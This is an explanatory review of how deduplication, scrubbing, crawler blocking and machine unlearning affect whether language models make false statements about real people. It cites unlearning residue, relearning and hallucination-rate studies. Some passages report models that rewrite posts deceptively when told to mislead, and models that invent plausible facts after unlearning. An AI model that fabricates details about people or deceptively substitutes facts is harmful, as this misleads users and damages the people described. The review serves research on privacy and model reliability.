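*ShadowBench* (2026), a test built around indirect questions, offers similar evidence. Researchers trained a model to forget Elon Musk, and after one pass through the training data, its answers overlapped far less with the original text. But on indirect questions, its written reasoning still named him almost every time, until further training damaged the model in general. In a separate check on 50 questions that Qwen3 had answered correctly, telling the model not to mention the person's name while reasoning cut its accuracy from 100% to 63%. That suggests models use the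 name to reach the answer.

A model can therefore still recognise a person's name after it stops answering questions about them correctly, at least under some methods. But these studies do not measure both name recognition and false statements for the same forgotten people, so the claim that recognising a name leads to more errors after partial removal is an inference.

### Deleting the facts, the name or both

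The inference does at least make predictions that somebody could test.

If only the facts about a person are removed, the name stays familiar but the answers are missing, so this case should produce the most fabrications about them. The fabrications should also be plausible, because the model builds them from whatever remains. *LEMUR* (2026), an unlearning method for models that handle images as well as text, partly illustrates this. In the examples its developers inspected, the model still described the person in a photograph correctly but replaced private facts with plausible false ones, sometimes with an invented justification. The developers regard this as the intended behaviour. The parallel is loose, because describing someone's hair and headband doesn't require recognising who they are.

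If developers mask a person's name throughout the training text but leave the story, the model should respond to questions that use the name as it would to questions about a stranger. It may still have the facts to answer questions about the story. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) reports a related result for unlearning. Several methods left Llama 3.1 8B close to its original state when questions omitted the person's usual name. The greater danger may be to other people, since the model might answer a question about who committed a crime with someone else's plausible name. The unlearned model that attributed a BBC quotation to Alessandro Russo made a mistake of this kind.

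If both the facts and the model's recognition of the name are gone, the model should respond to the name as it would to any other name absent from its training data. This removes the additional risk from a familiar name, but not the ordinary risk that a model invents facts about people it has no data on. In *FAME* (2025), a test of unlearning with fictional actors, the retrained reference model gave wrong answers about actors absent from its training data, as the test's developers expected.

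The main objection to the prediction for removing only the facts is that familiarity may fade with them. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names by whether the model could recall facts about them, so their "known" signal may partly track those facts. In Haiku, features specific to Michael Jordan activated the "known answer" features, so deleting enough of what the model knows about him might stop those features from activating.

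If that is right, the risk of false statements is greatest when enough data remains to keep the name familiar but too little to answer the question. A celebrity whose name appears in thousands of documents could stay in that state through many deletions. If a private person is mentioned in only two news stories, the model might stop recognising the name after the first deletion, or might never have recognised it at all. The prediction is therefore strongest for well-known people, although even some facts about them may have appeared only once in the training data and never been learned reliably.

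Researchers could test this by applying each kind of removal to copies of a model that normally gives no answer to questions about invented names. They could then measure the familiarity signals and the false answers for both famous and little-known people.

### How often current models guess

How much harm a missing fact does also depends on the model's general tendency to guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test run by an independent firm, measures this tendency on open questions, of which there are 3,000 according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It defines the hallucination rate as

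wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The rate varies widely among current models. In the firm's November 2026 results, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, the setting that allows it the most computation. In late October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model doesn't need to know a lot to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest, at 8%.

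The rate can also change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

The hallucination rate leaves out every question a model answers correctly, so a high rate does not mean that most of the model's answers are false. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, more than any other model at the time, with a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave false answers to about 37% of all questions. If the same model had known 90% of the answers and guessed just as readily, it would have given false answers to about 9%.

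Removal can lead a model to make more false statements, because it turns questions the model could answer into questions it can't. Suppose a model loses 100 facts it used to give correctly, and treats the resulting questions like any others it can't answer. If it answers 59% of such questions falsely, it would make 59 new false statements, compared with four if the rate is 4%. The choice of model could then matter more to the person concerned than the choice of removal method.

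These figures may not carry over to people. The test covers business, humanities and social sciences, science and engineering, health, law, and software, with no separate category for questions about individuals. Its results also don't show how the rate varies with the familiarity of a name. If the familiar-name explanation is correct, a model that rarely guesses in general could still guess often about a well-known person whose facts have been removed.

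## Deduplication, scrubbing and blocked sources before training

If a fact is removed before training, the model has no correct answer to suppress later, but it may still guess at what is missing. Deduplication mainly affects guessing, because a model learns a fact less reliably from one mention than from ten. Scrubbing and blocking sources can also leave the model with misleading or false text.

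### The singleton bound

The theoretical case against deduplication starts from a theorem about facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain assumptions, and with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

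- The fabrication rate is the share of false statements when the model writes freely, without a question.
- n is the number of training documents, each of which contains at most one fact.
- The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n.
- Miscalibration runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. In a calibrated model, statements that the model produces with a given probability have, on average, that same frequency in the language it learned from.
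- The last two terms are small when plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. With a million documents, 7/√n is 0.7 percentage points.

The proof relies on a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the training documents contain facts that appear only once in the training data, about 20% of further text from the same source would state facts absent from that data. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much probability to unseen statements, but it can't distinguish which are true, and almost all of them are false.

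The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what somebody had for lunch. It also gives no reason to expect a model to make things up about facts that usually appear several times in its training data.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their newer formula gives a higher minimum error rate for personal data such as birthdays. There are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so the older formula would subtract 300/364, or 82 percentage points, from the singleton rate and leave almost no guaranteed minimum. The newer one subtracts 2/364, or about half a point. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to about the singleton rate, so the minimum is close to the lowest error rate such a model can reach.

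The proof assumes that all unseen facts are about equally likely to turn up. This is doubtful for people, because an unseen fact about a celebrity is much more likely to turn up than one about a private person. *Innovation* (2026) points out that weakening this assumption can make the guarantee disappear once the training set is large enough.

### Counting facts before and after deduplication

In an example set of ten training sentences, one fact appears in five sentences, another in three, and two appear once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. Exact deduplication leaves one sentence for each of the four facts, so the rate becomes 4/4, or 100%. Ten sentences are far too few for the theorem, but the proportions would be the same with ten million. Putting the new rate into the formula seems to show that deduplication raises the minimum fabrication rate from 20% to 100%.

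Turing's estimate doesn't work on deduplicated text because it needs a random sample. Deduplication deleted the copies, so every fact now appears once, and the number of facts that appear once no longer indicates how many are missing. Deduplication removed six sentences but no facts, so about 20% of further text from the original source would still be new to the model.

The theorem also holds for any training method, so we can treat deduplication as the first step of training. The singleton rate to use is then the original 20%, and deduplication can change the guaranteed minimum only by changing the model's miscalibration.

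Paraphrases also complicate the count, because Kalai and Vempala count facts rather than sentences. If the five sentences about the first fact are all worded differently, exact deduplication deletes none of them. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contains duplicates and is not a random sample.

So the theorem doesn't show that deduplication makes fabrication more common. A real model can still fabricate much more often than the theorem's minimum, though. If it needs repetition to learn a fact properly, deleting the copies could increase fabrication, but only experiments can show whether it does.

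### What happens when some facts repeat

The closest experiments are by Miao and Kearns (2025; final version February 2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They began with a bigram model, one of the simplest kinds of language model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list from the film database IMDb, containing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They counted a list as a fabrication if it matched no real film, for example because it had the wrong director.

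Each model trained on 10,000 lists and then produced 10,000 of its own. Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate by changing how unevenly the facts were repeated. As the rate rose from 0 to 100%, fabrication rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Fabrication rose less than the singleton rate did, which is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

They then gave some lists extra weight without changing the singleton rate. In some cases, giving extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 lists in a training set, about 6%, halved fabrication. Giving extra weight to every list had no effect, because the model depends only on relative counts. Deduplication removes the uneven repetition that reduced fabrication here.

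A more realistic test fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, all small models by current standards, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography included a name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job title and employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. At lower rates, the models learned faster, fabricated less and recalled facts more accurately.

The best-known result comes from T5-Small, on a training set with a singleton rate of about 28%. After two thirds of the training, Miao and Kearns began repeating 5% of the biographies ten times each. Fabrication fell by roughly 40%. But the effect depended on the model and on the timing:

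| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Little or no change in fabrication | Fabrication fell | Little or no change |
| GPT2-Medium and GPT2-Large | Fabrication fell by 8–10% | Fabrication rose | Little or no change |

This reversal matters because most current chatbots share GPT-2's basic design rather than T5's. With that design, late repetition made things worse, although it had worked very well in T5-Small, and early repetition helped modestly. Miao and Kearns suspect that the two designs learn from repeated text differently, but they didn't test this.

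They present their results as a challenge to deduplicating everything. The challenge seems fair, but they never compared models trained on the same text before and after deduplication. They kept the size of the training set fixed, so a set with many repeats contained fewer different people, and the model had less to learn. Deduplication instead shortens the text and keeps all the people.

Their fabrication rate also comes from biographies that the model wrote unprompted. They separately measured errors on prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". In T5-Small, these errors stayed about level after the late repetition but kept falling under ordinary training. Someone who asks a chatbot about a named person is giving it a prompt of this kind, and might have been better off with ordinary training.

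Miao and Kearns think that repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated examples, so it produces them more often and produces facts it has learned poorly less often. They warn that this could bias a model towards whatever its developers repeat. A model could therefore fabricate less overall by writing more about the repeated people, while its answers about everyone else stay as bad as before. Miao and Kearns expect better results from repeating only singleton facts, but they repeated a random selection.

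### What deduplication protects

Developers have good reasons to deduplicate. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 finding by Lee and colleagues that duplication strongly increases memorisation. If a private phone number appears on fifty pages, deleting 49 copies makes a model less likely to reproduce it. Later work found that this protection is incomplete, because near-copies and very heavily repeated passages can survive, but it did not overturn the link between duplication and memorisation. Miao and Kearns add that too much repetition might also make a model worse at tasks that need a general rule, such as arithmetic.

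Deduplication can improve accuracy too. Kalai and colleagues list false training text as a separate cause of false answers, and websites copy false stories as readily as true ones. Reducing fifty copies of a false accusation to one should make the model less likely to repeat it. But the software doesn't check whether a story is true, so it would also cut fifty copies of a report clearing someone down to one.

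The effect on a particular person therefore depends on what the copies say. It would make sense to deduplicate contact details strictly and well-sourced biographical facts less strictly, though someone would have to test whether that works in a large model.

### Training again without the documents

A more direct approach is to delete documents about a subject, train a new model and ask it questions. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) describes such an experiment with trivia questions, grouped by how many relevant documents appeared in C4, a large collection of web text. The researchers picked 100 questions from each group, deleted all the documents relevant to them and trained a new model.

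The model did poorly both before and after the deletion on subjects that had few relevant documents, but it did significantly worse afterwards on subjects that had many. The new model was trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general but would not alone explain why the loss was concentrated on well-documented subjects.

This supports the earlier point that removal can add few errors about people the model already mostly got wrong. It also suggests that, if accuracy depends on the number of documents, deleting nine tenths of the pages about a famous person should move the model's accuracy towards its level for someone much less famous. The name might still be familiar to the model, and low accuracy combined with a familiar name seems most likely to produce confident errors.

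But the experiment removed all the relevant documents it could find and measured only right answers, so we can't tell whether the lost right answers became false answers or abstentions. A proper test of partial removal would delete different shares of the documents about each person, train a model on each version of the data, and count false answers and abstentions separately. Training a model for every version would be expensive, but using a small model and invented people would make it affordable.

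### When removing one person's data exposes another's

Borkar and colleagues retrained a model after partial removal and found that the removal affected people whose data they had left in. They inserted real email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails, into Wikipedia text, each exactly once. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on this text, gave it 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it wrote out.

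Next they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the same prompts. The deleted addresses no longer appeared in the output, but the model now wrote out others it had not revealed before. The prompts stopped producing new addresses only after four rounds of deletion. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones.

To control for randomness in retraining, Borkar and colleagues also trained five new models without deleting anything. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed a larger number of distinct addresses. The newly exposed addresses had already been unusually predictable to the original model, which suggests they were close to being memorised from the start.

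All of this concerns leaks of true data, such as addresses. These leaks are a privacy problem, but they aren't evidence that removing one person's data makes a model say false things about another. Because the experiment shows that a deletion can affect people who never asked for one, anyone testing a removal for accuracy should also ask the model about other people.

Text left in the training data can help bring out personal data that a model saw earlier, even if the text merely shares a name with the person. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that became extractable only later in training, after the model had seen further text. When they removed the later text that contained names from those addresses and repeated that stretch of training, all but 10 were no longer extractable. The experiment measured recall of correct addresses and did not test whether overlapping names also lead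 models to mix up facts about two people.

### Masks and substitute names

Deduplication leaves at least one copy of a sentence intact, but scrubbing changes the sentence and can alter what it says about someone. An invented example of such a sentence is "Court reporter Anna Keller attended the fraud trial of Paul Brandt."

| Treatment | Text used for training | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
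| Mask both names | Court reporter NAME attended the fraud trial of NAME. | Very little, as the sentence no longer links anyone to the trial |
| Mask her occupation and his name | OCCUPATION Anna Keller attended the fraud trial of NAME. | The model may take Keller for the defendant |
| Substitute a name | Court reporter Anna Keller attended the fraud trial of Thomas Weber. | The model may link real people called Thomas Weber to fraud |
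| Use broader true terms | A journalist attended the criminal trial of a man. | The model learns less, but nothing false |

The masks in the second row hide two pieces of personal data but make the sentence more dangerous. Real tools also mask inconsistently. *PAAC* (2026), which is about hiding details in questions before sending them to an outside model, gives an example in which Clarence's granddaughter Emily helps her brother Michael move to college. One tool masked only Michael's name, so anyone can still work out that the masked person is Clarence's grandson.

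Better scrubbing software only partly helps. *Privasis* (2026) reports that even leading models struggle to scrub long records, so it breaks the records into smaller pieces. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that attackers can often use the clues a tool leaves behind to reconstruct what it removed. A model could pick up the same clues during training. The result is a leak if the clues point clearly to one person, but may be a false association if they fit several people.

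Scrubbing can also delete the details that distinguish people who share a name. Magnussen and Böhme describe a model that merged two American senators, Felix Grundy (served 1829 to 1838) and Joseph R. Grundy (served 1929 to 1930), into one senator with two terms a century apart. They don't blame scrubbing for this error, but a tool that removed first names and dates would make such errors harder to avoid.

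Substitutes carry a risk that masks do not, because a substitute looks like a fact. *Sanitization or Deception?* (Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies this risk in posts that people might write online. In one example, a user announces the birth of a first baby, which suggests an age of 25 to 30. A good rewrite omits that the baby is the first, which widens the plausible range to 25 to 40. A deceptive rewrite says the user welcomed a child during "my senior mid-term examination", which would lead a reader to confidently put the user's age at 20 to 22.

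To tell these cases apart, they had one model guess private details from a post and state its confidence. For posts on a given topic, their measure of confidence is

confidence boost = log₂(average confidence after reading ÷ probability of the best guess from the topic alone).

If the topic alone gives the best guess a 50% chance and the model is 80% confident after reading the post, the boost is log₂(1.6), or about 0.68. A matching measure uses the share of correct guesses instead of confidence. If both measures fall, the rewrite has protected the user's privacy, but if correct guesses fall while confidence stays high, it has misled the reader.

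Paudel and colleagues had three models rewrite invented Reddit-style posts, with instructions either to hide private details or to mislead. Correct guesses about those details fell in both cases, and fell further with the instruction to mislead, so a test that counted only correct guesses would have scored the misleading rewrites as better. The researchers conclude that current models can hide private details but sometimes deceive readers when they do.

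They did not train a model on the rewritten posts, so it is an inference, though a small one, that the rewriting would lead to false answers. A model trained on the post about the examination could repeat that its author had a baby as a student. That would be false, but the model would not have made it up, because the training text supports it.

*Say Something Else* (2026) defends replacing private details with false ones. If an employee who is absent for a private reason tells their manager they are at a training session, the manager still knows everything needed to plan for the absence. On this view, the employee is managing what others learn about them, as people do all the time, and is not harmfully deceiving anyone. This argument is persuasive for a message with one recipient and a clear purpose, but much weaker for training data, where a developer chooses the substitute and a later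 user may ask about the detail that is now false.

*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) offers a way to avoid this problem by replacing sensitive details with broader descriptions that are still true. A language model proposes several replacements for each detail, such as "a town in southern Germany" for "Tübingen". The method then tries to guess the original from each replacement and its context, and keeps the most informative one for which the guess fails. A model trained on the resulting text might still guess at the missing town, but it would not have learned a wrong one from the text.

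### When reliable sources opt out

Website owners can keep their pages out of future training data by blocking crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. They usually do this with robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages crawlers may visit, but compliance is voluntary. Some sites also configure their servers to refuse requests from particular crawlers.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. They checked the sites' robots.txt files for rules against 63 AI crawlers, including OpenAI's GPTBot, and used archived copies to see how the rules changed over time. They also sent requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI, to see which servers refused them.

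| Measure | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt bars at least one AI crawler, September 2023 | 23% | 4.6% |
| robots.txt bars at least one AI crawler, May 2025 | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| robots.txt bars GPTBot, May 2025 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| Server refuses ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Server refuses both Anthropic crawlers | 16.9% | 9.8% |

If GPTBot obeyed every robots.txt file, it could visit about 47 of every 100 reputable sites and 95 of every 100 misinformation sites, so an even mix would become roughly one reputable site for every two misinformation sites. Server refusals are more evenly spread, with almost no difference between the two groups for ClaudeBot, so robots.txt files alone probably overstate the gap in what crawlers can reach.

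The effect on training data is even less certain. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check whether crawlers obeyed the rules, what ended up in any training set, or how models answered questions. A developer may have copies of a site from before it blocked crawlers, or may pay the publisher for access. Developers can also filter out unreliable sites after collecting them. The study's figures are evidence of a growing difference between what reliable and unreliable sites permit, which could make models less accurate if developers do not correct for it.

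This kind of removal can harm an individual because it is selective. Suppose a newspaper reports both a criminal charge and the later acquittal, while a gossip site copies only the charge. If the newspaper blocks crawlers and the gossip site does not, a model may learn about the charge but not the acquittal. The person had no say in the decision and probably doesn't know about it. If only the newspaper had covered the person, the block would remove both the charge and the acquittal, leaving the ordinary risk that a model guesses about someone missing from its training data.

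## What unlearning leaves behind

Unlike cleaning data before training, unlearning has to remove facts a model has already learned, by adjusting weights that the model also uses for everything else. There is now strong evidence that most methods stop a model from giving an answer but leave much of what produced it in place. It is much less clear whether these leftovers lead the model to say false things, because almost every test counts only the true details that come back.

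### How the main methods work

Most unlearning is further training with a target in two parts. Xu and colleagues write it in roughly this form:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

A loss is a number that training is meant to reduce. The retain loss is small when the model still predicts the retain set well, and λ sets how much weight this loss gets. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

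Gradient ascent, the reversed training of earlier sections, uses

forget loss = log(probability of the original answer).

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so gradient ascent pushes an answer's probability down as hard when it is already one in a million as it did at the start. This helps explain why the method so often leaves models producing gibberish.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, eases off as it goes. It uses the ratio r, the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning:

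forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β).

The strength of the push on the answer is 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β). With β at 0.1, a value used in *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the push starts at 1, the same as in gradient ascent. It falls to 0.77 once the answer has become a hundred times less likely, and to 0.18 once it has become ten billion times less likely. A 20-token answer becomes ten billion times less likely if each token becomes about three times less likely.

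Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on the model's internal activity. Its forget loss is

‖representation of the forgotten text − c × random direction‖²,

the squared distance between the model's representation at a chosen layer and a fixed random target of length c. The retain loss keeps the representations of other text close to what they were.

Another family of methods trains the model on a replacement answer. The replacement can be "I don't know" or the answer to a different question. Developers call the second approach random mapping, and it deliberately teaches the model false statements.

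Gradient ascent and NPO depend only on how probable certain answers are after certain questions. Many weight changes would lower that probability, and the retain loss favours those that disturb little else. A small change near the output is often enough. Chen and colleagues compared the layers of a 28-layer model before and after unlearning, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. With NPO, similarity stayed above 0.98 until it dropped sharply at layer 24. RMU reduced similarity to 0.83 at layer 20, but also ruined the model's ability to answer questions about the news.

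### Details that come back after brief training

Relearning can measure what remained in a model, provided the further training doesn't contain the answer. In an early test of this kind, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024, *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*) used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of the invented authors in TOFU. They then trained it briefly on material about one of an author's books and asked it about another book that the material never named.

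One of these authors, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". After unlearning, the model completed the list of his books with "Tensor Law" instead of "Le Petit Sultan". Brief training on questions about "Promise by the Seine" restored the correct title. When the unlearning had been light, this kind of training restored more than 70% of the missing titles, but longer unlearning made them harder to restore. In a parallel test on Harry Potter, the unlearned model named the defender of the house-elves as "Emily". It answered "Hermione Granger" again after training on passages that never mentioned her.

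Chen and colleagues tested 19 methods on personal details from the Enron emails. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on the emails and on news articles, then used each method to try to remove a fifth of the personal records. For each method, the table shows how often the model gave the right detail for the records targeted for removal. For the original model and the retrained reference, it shows how often they gave the right detail across all the records.

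| Model | Right when asked directly | Right after brief further training | Score on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.53% | 60.60% | 27.4 |
| Retrained reference | 0.02% | 13.14% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49% | 54.27% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.49% | 56.83% | 23.8 |
| RMU | 0.00% | 18.32% | 8.4 |

Chen and colleagues stress that for 15 of the 19 methods, the rate rose by more than 50 percentage points after the further training. That overstates the residue somewhat, since the rate for the original model also rose by 46 points. The extra training evidently made the model better at this kind of question, whatever it knew. The retrained reference is the fairer comparison. It had never seen the details and still reached 13%, presumably because company email addresses follow from people's names. The NPO model, with the same amount of extra training, scored 44 points higher, and that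 gap is hard to explain unless the details were still in the weights. (The gradient-ascent model had more extra training than the reference, so its figure is less clean.)

The same team repeated the test on birth dates and birthplaces from TOFU and found a smaller but still clear residue. After the further training, the model unlearned with gradient ascent answered correctly 26% of the time and the one unlearned with NPO 38%, compared with 2% for the retrained reference.

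The further training may not need to be about the person. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that a shared topic plays only a limited part in restoring forgotten content, and that similar sentence structure matters more. If so, a company that adapts an unlearned model to an unrelated task could restore details about the person without knowing it.

### Traces that the answers don't show

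Private information can still be recoverable from a model's probabilities after its answers stop revealing it. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained models to memorise these details, then applied five unlearning methods. After one version of gradient ascent, a model answered questions about the forgotten postcodes with strings of digits and scored 100% for forgetting. An audit with full access to its probabilities still recovered about 97% of those postcodes.

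That figure comes from only five people. The same audit also recovered birth years and blood types, for which the forget set covered 20 people. In the retrained reference model, it did no better than chance. Training a model to say "I don't know" left even more information in the model. The forgetting score for birth years was 82% when the researchers read the model's answers and 3% when they audited it.

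One can also detect that a text was in the training data without recovering its contents. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (ICML 2025) reports that an audit could still identify unlearned texts with very high confidence. It also reports that comparing a model before and after unlearning can reveal more about the removed text than the original model alone, because the differences between the two versions point to what was removed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) found information about unlearned material in models' internal representations on three benchmarks.

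Not every method leaves too much behind. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) compares several methods with the retrained reference on a benchmark that scores how well a model answers questions about forgotten news articles or books. On the news articles, NPO came close to the reference, scoring 32.9 against 31.7. On the books, it scored 0 against 30.3 and badly damaged the model's other abilities. Even on the news articles, NPO scored 109 on a measure of detectable traces, where 0 is ideal and the original model scored −99. A model can therefore look properly cleaned on one measure of residue but not on another.

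Facts unlearned in one language can remain in others. In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into ten languages and unlearned the TOFU authors in one language at a time, using the multilingual model Aya-Expanse 8B. After unlearning in English with their main method, gradient difference (gradient ascent with a retain loss), the right answers lost nearly all their probability in English but kept 25% of it in French, 50% in Russian and 88% in Hindi. With NPO, they kept 26% in English, 71% in French and 98% in Hindi.

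Unlearning in Hindi left 80% in English, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little training text. Similarity in sentence structure was the best predictor of how far forgetting carried over from one language to another. These results are based on the probabilities of prepared answers, not on free replies. Still, if a person's story ran in several countries, the removal would need to be tested in each country's languages.

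### Facts that follow from other facts

A model that has unlearned a fact may still keep other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this superficial unlearning. It calls unlearning deep if the target fact no longer follows, by a given set of rules, from the facts the model keeps.

Suppose a model has learned that Anna is Ben's sister, that Ben's mother is Carla, and that Anna's mother is Carla. Deleting only the last fact is superficial, because the other two still suggest it. Deep unlearning has to remove at least one of those two as well, and preferably no more than necessary. One of them is the identity of Ben's mother, and Ben may not have asked for any deletion. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing a fact back to the premises that support it, and notes that TOFU and similar benchmarks don't check for this.

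*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as the one above, extracts related facts from the model and has a strong language model judge whether the target can be inferred from them. This is a sensible test of privacy, since a determined reader could do the same. But the judge does the inference, and the unlearned model may hold both premises without ever combining them when someone asks about Anna's mother.

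If the model does combine the two leftover facts, its answer depends on the rule that siblings share a mother, which isn't always true. Anna and Ben could be half-siblings with different mothers, in which case the model would name the wrong woman. The deleted fact would have prevented this error.

### Requests that don't match what the model knows

All of this assumes that the forget set contains the right facts. A person who asks for removal can list what is online about them, but can't see which parts of it the model learned. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the list is wrong.

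Kim and colleagues chose 20 TOFU authors and divided 15 questions about each into three groups of five. The model had learned the facts in two groups and had never seen those in the third. The researchers ran gradient ascent twice, once on a request to unlearn only one of the learned groups and once on a request that also included the unseen group. The table gives the average probability of the right answer.

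| Questions | Before | After a request for known facts only | After a request that adds unseen facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the request | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known facts about the same authors, left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Facts about other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

With the narrower request, which covered half of what the model knew about each of the 20 authors, its recall of the other half declined hardly more than its recall of facts about everybody else. Adding unseen facts to the request removed little more of the targeted information and did considerably more harm to the model's recall of facts about other authors. A cautious person who lists everything in a removal request might therefore make the model worse at describing other people.

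Chen and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. When they used gradient ascent on a fifth of the Enron records, the model stopped giving the details in the other four fifths just as thoroughly. Whether unlearning one record affected another depended on whether training on the two pushed the weights in the same direction, not on who had corresponded with whom. All the Enron questions followed one template, whereas the questions about a TOFU author vary, so the two results are probably compatible. Suppression seems to depend more on the form of a record than on the identity of the person in it, so it could miss half of one person's biography and still affect a stranger's email address.

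Kim and colleagues propose building the forget set by asking the model about a person and keeping only the claims it repeats consistently. The resulting set covered 38% of the facts the model had learned, against 16% for a much larger set built with an older method. The marking was strict, giving no credit when several short questions together covered one long answer, but even the best set probably missed many facts.

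They also asked several unlearned models what one invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, identifies as in terms of gender, and compared the answers. The expected answer was that she is part of the LGBTQ+ community.

- The model unlearned with the original training questions repeated itself, calling her name "a term used to identify the gender of a person".
- Models unlearned with two poorer forget sets still gave the expected answer.
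- A version of the new method without the consistency filter replied that she "identifies as a female", which Kim and colleagues class as a fabricated attribute.
- The full method produced a reply that it was not clear.

In one reply that Kim and colleagues count as a simple leak, the unlearned model said that Hsiao is part of the LGBTQ+ community, "identifying as a lesbian". Neither the expected answer nor the original model's reply included the quoted detail. The unlearned model seems to have kept a true statement about her and added a more specific one.

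### Whether the leftovers combine into false statements

Most studies of what unlearning leaves behind could not have detected an increase in false statements about people, because they only measure how much true information the model still reveals. Parii, van Osch and Sun (2025), in *Machine Unlearning of Personally Identifiable Information in Large Language Models*, test unlearning more thoroughly than most, using reworded questions, reversed ones (whose number is this?) and ones that use one personal detail to ask for another. But their score is the share of prompts that reveal the correct person's details, so a wrong phone number counts as successful unlearning.

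Some unlearning tests give a false answer a higher score than an honest one. In the test by Hu, Tian and colleagues, a wrong blood type gets full marks for forgetting. If the model says "I don't know", the scoring program picks one of the eight blood types at random. That pick is right one time in eight, so the honest reply scores only 87.5% on average.

Their scoring of birth years has a different flaw. The score rises with the answer's distance from the true year, up to a limit of 20 years, and a reply with no number gets the full mark. NPO scored only 55%, well below the other methods, and they take this as a sign that it had not fully erased the years. But the invented birth years ran from 1975 to 2005, and a model that picked one at random would score about 50%, so the NPO model may have been making up plausible years. In one example, it said that Emma Harris was born in 1981, and the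 true year was 1980. One answer isn't enough to tell whether that was a lucky guess or a half-erased memory.

A better score can be calculated from the results in *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025). The paper used GPT-4o to judge whether an unlearned model's answer was closest to the truth, to the retrained reference's answer or to one of several prepared wrong answers. It reports how often the answer was not closest to the truth and how often it was closest to the reference's. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the share of answers closest to a prepared wrong answer. This score would separate errors that resemble the reference's from other errors, but it would still miss cases in which the reference's own answer is false.

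The evidence shows that leftover information and false statements can occur together. In the "Tensor Law" example, the model gave a false title while the true one was still recoverable from its weights, so the error came from suppressing the fact rather than losing it.

Some evidence also suggests that models build false answers out of true parts. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's internal activity away from forgotten facts while the model answers. The paper treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as an author, "father's profession" and "architect". Steering removes the object but leaves the subject and the relation, so the model fills in another object of the right kind. In one example, the model produced the right number of biographical details and the right type of influence, but attached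 them to the wrong parent. In another, it invented a book title.

If a model made the same kind of mistake about a real person, it could name the wrong party to a court case rather than the wrong parent. But these are a few selected answers about invented authors, so they show that such recombination happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

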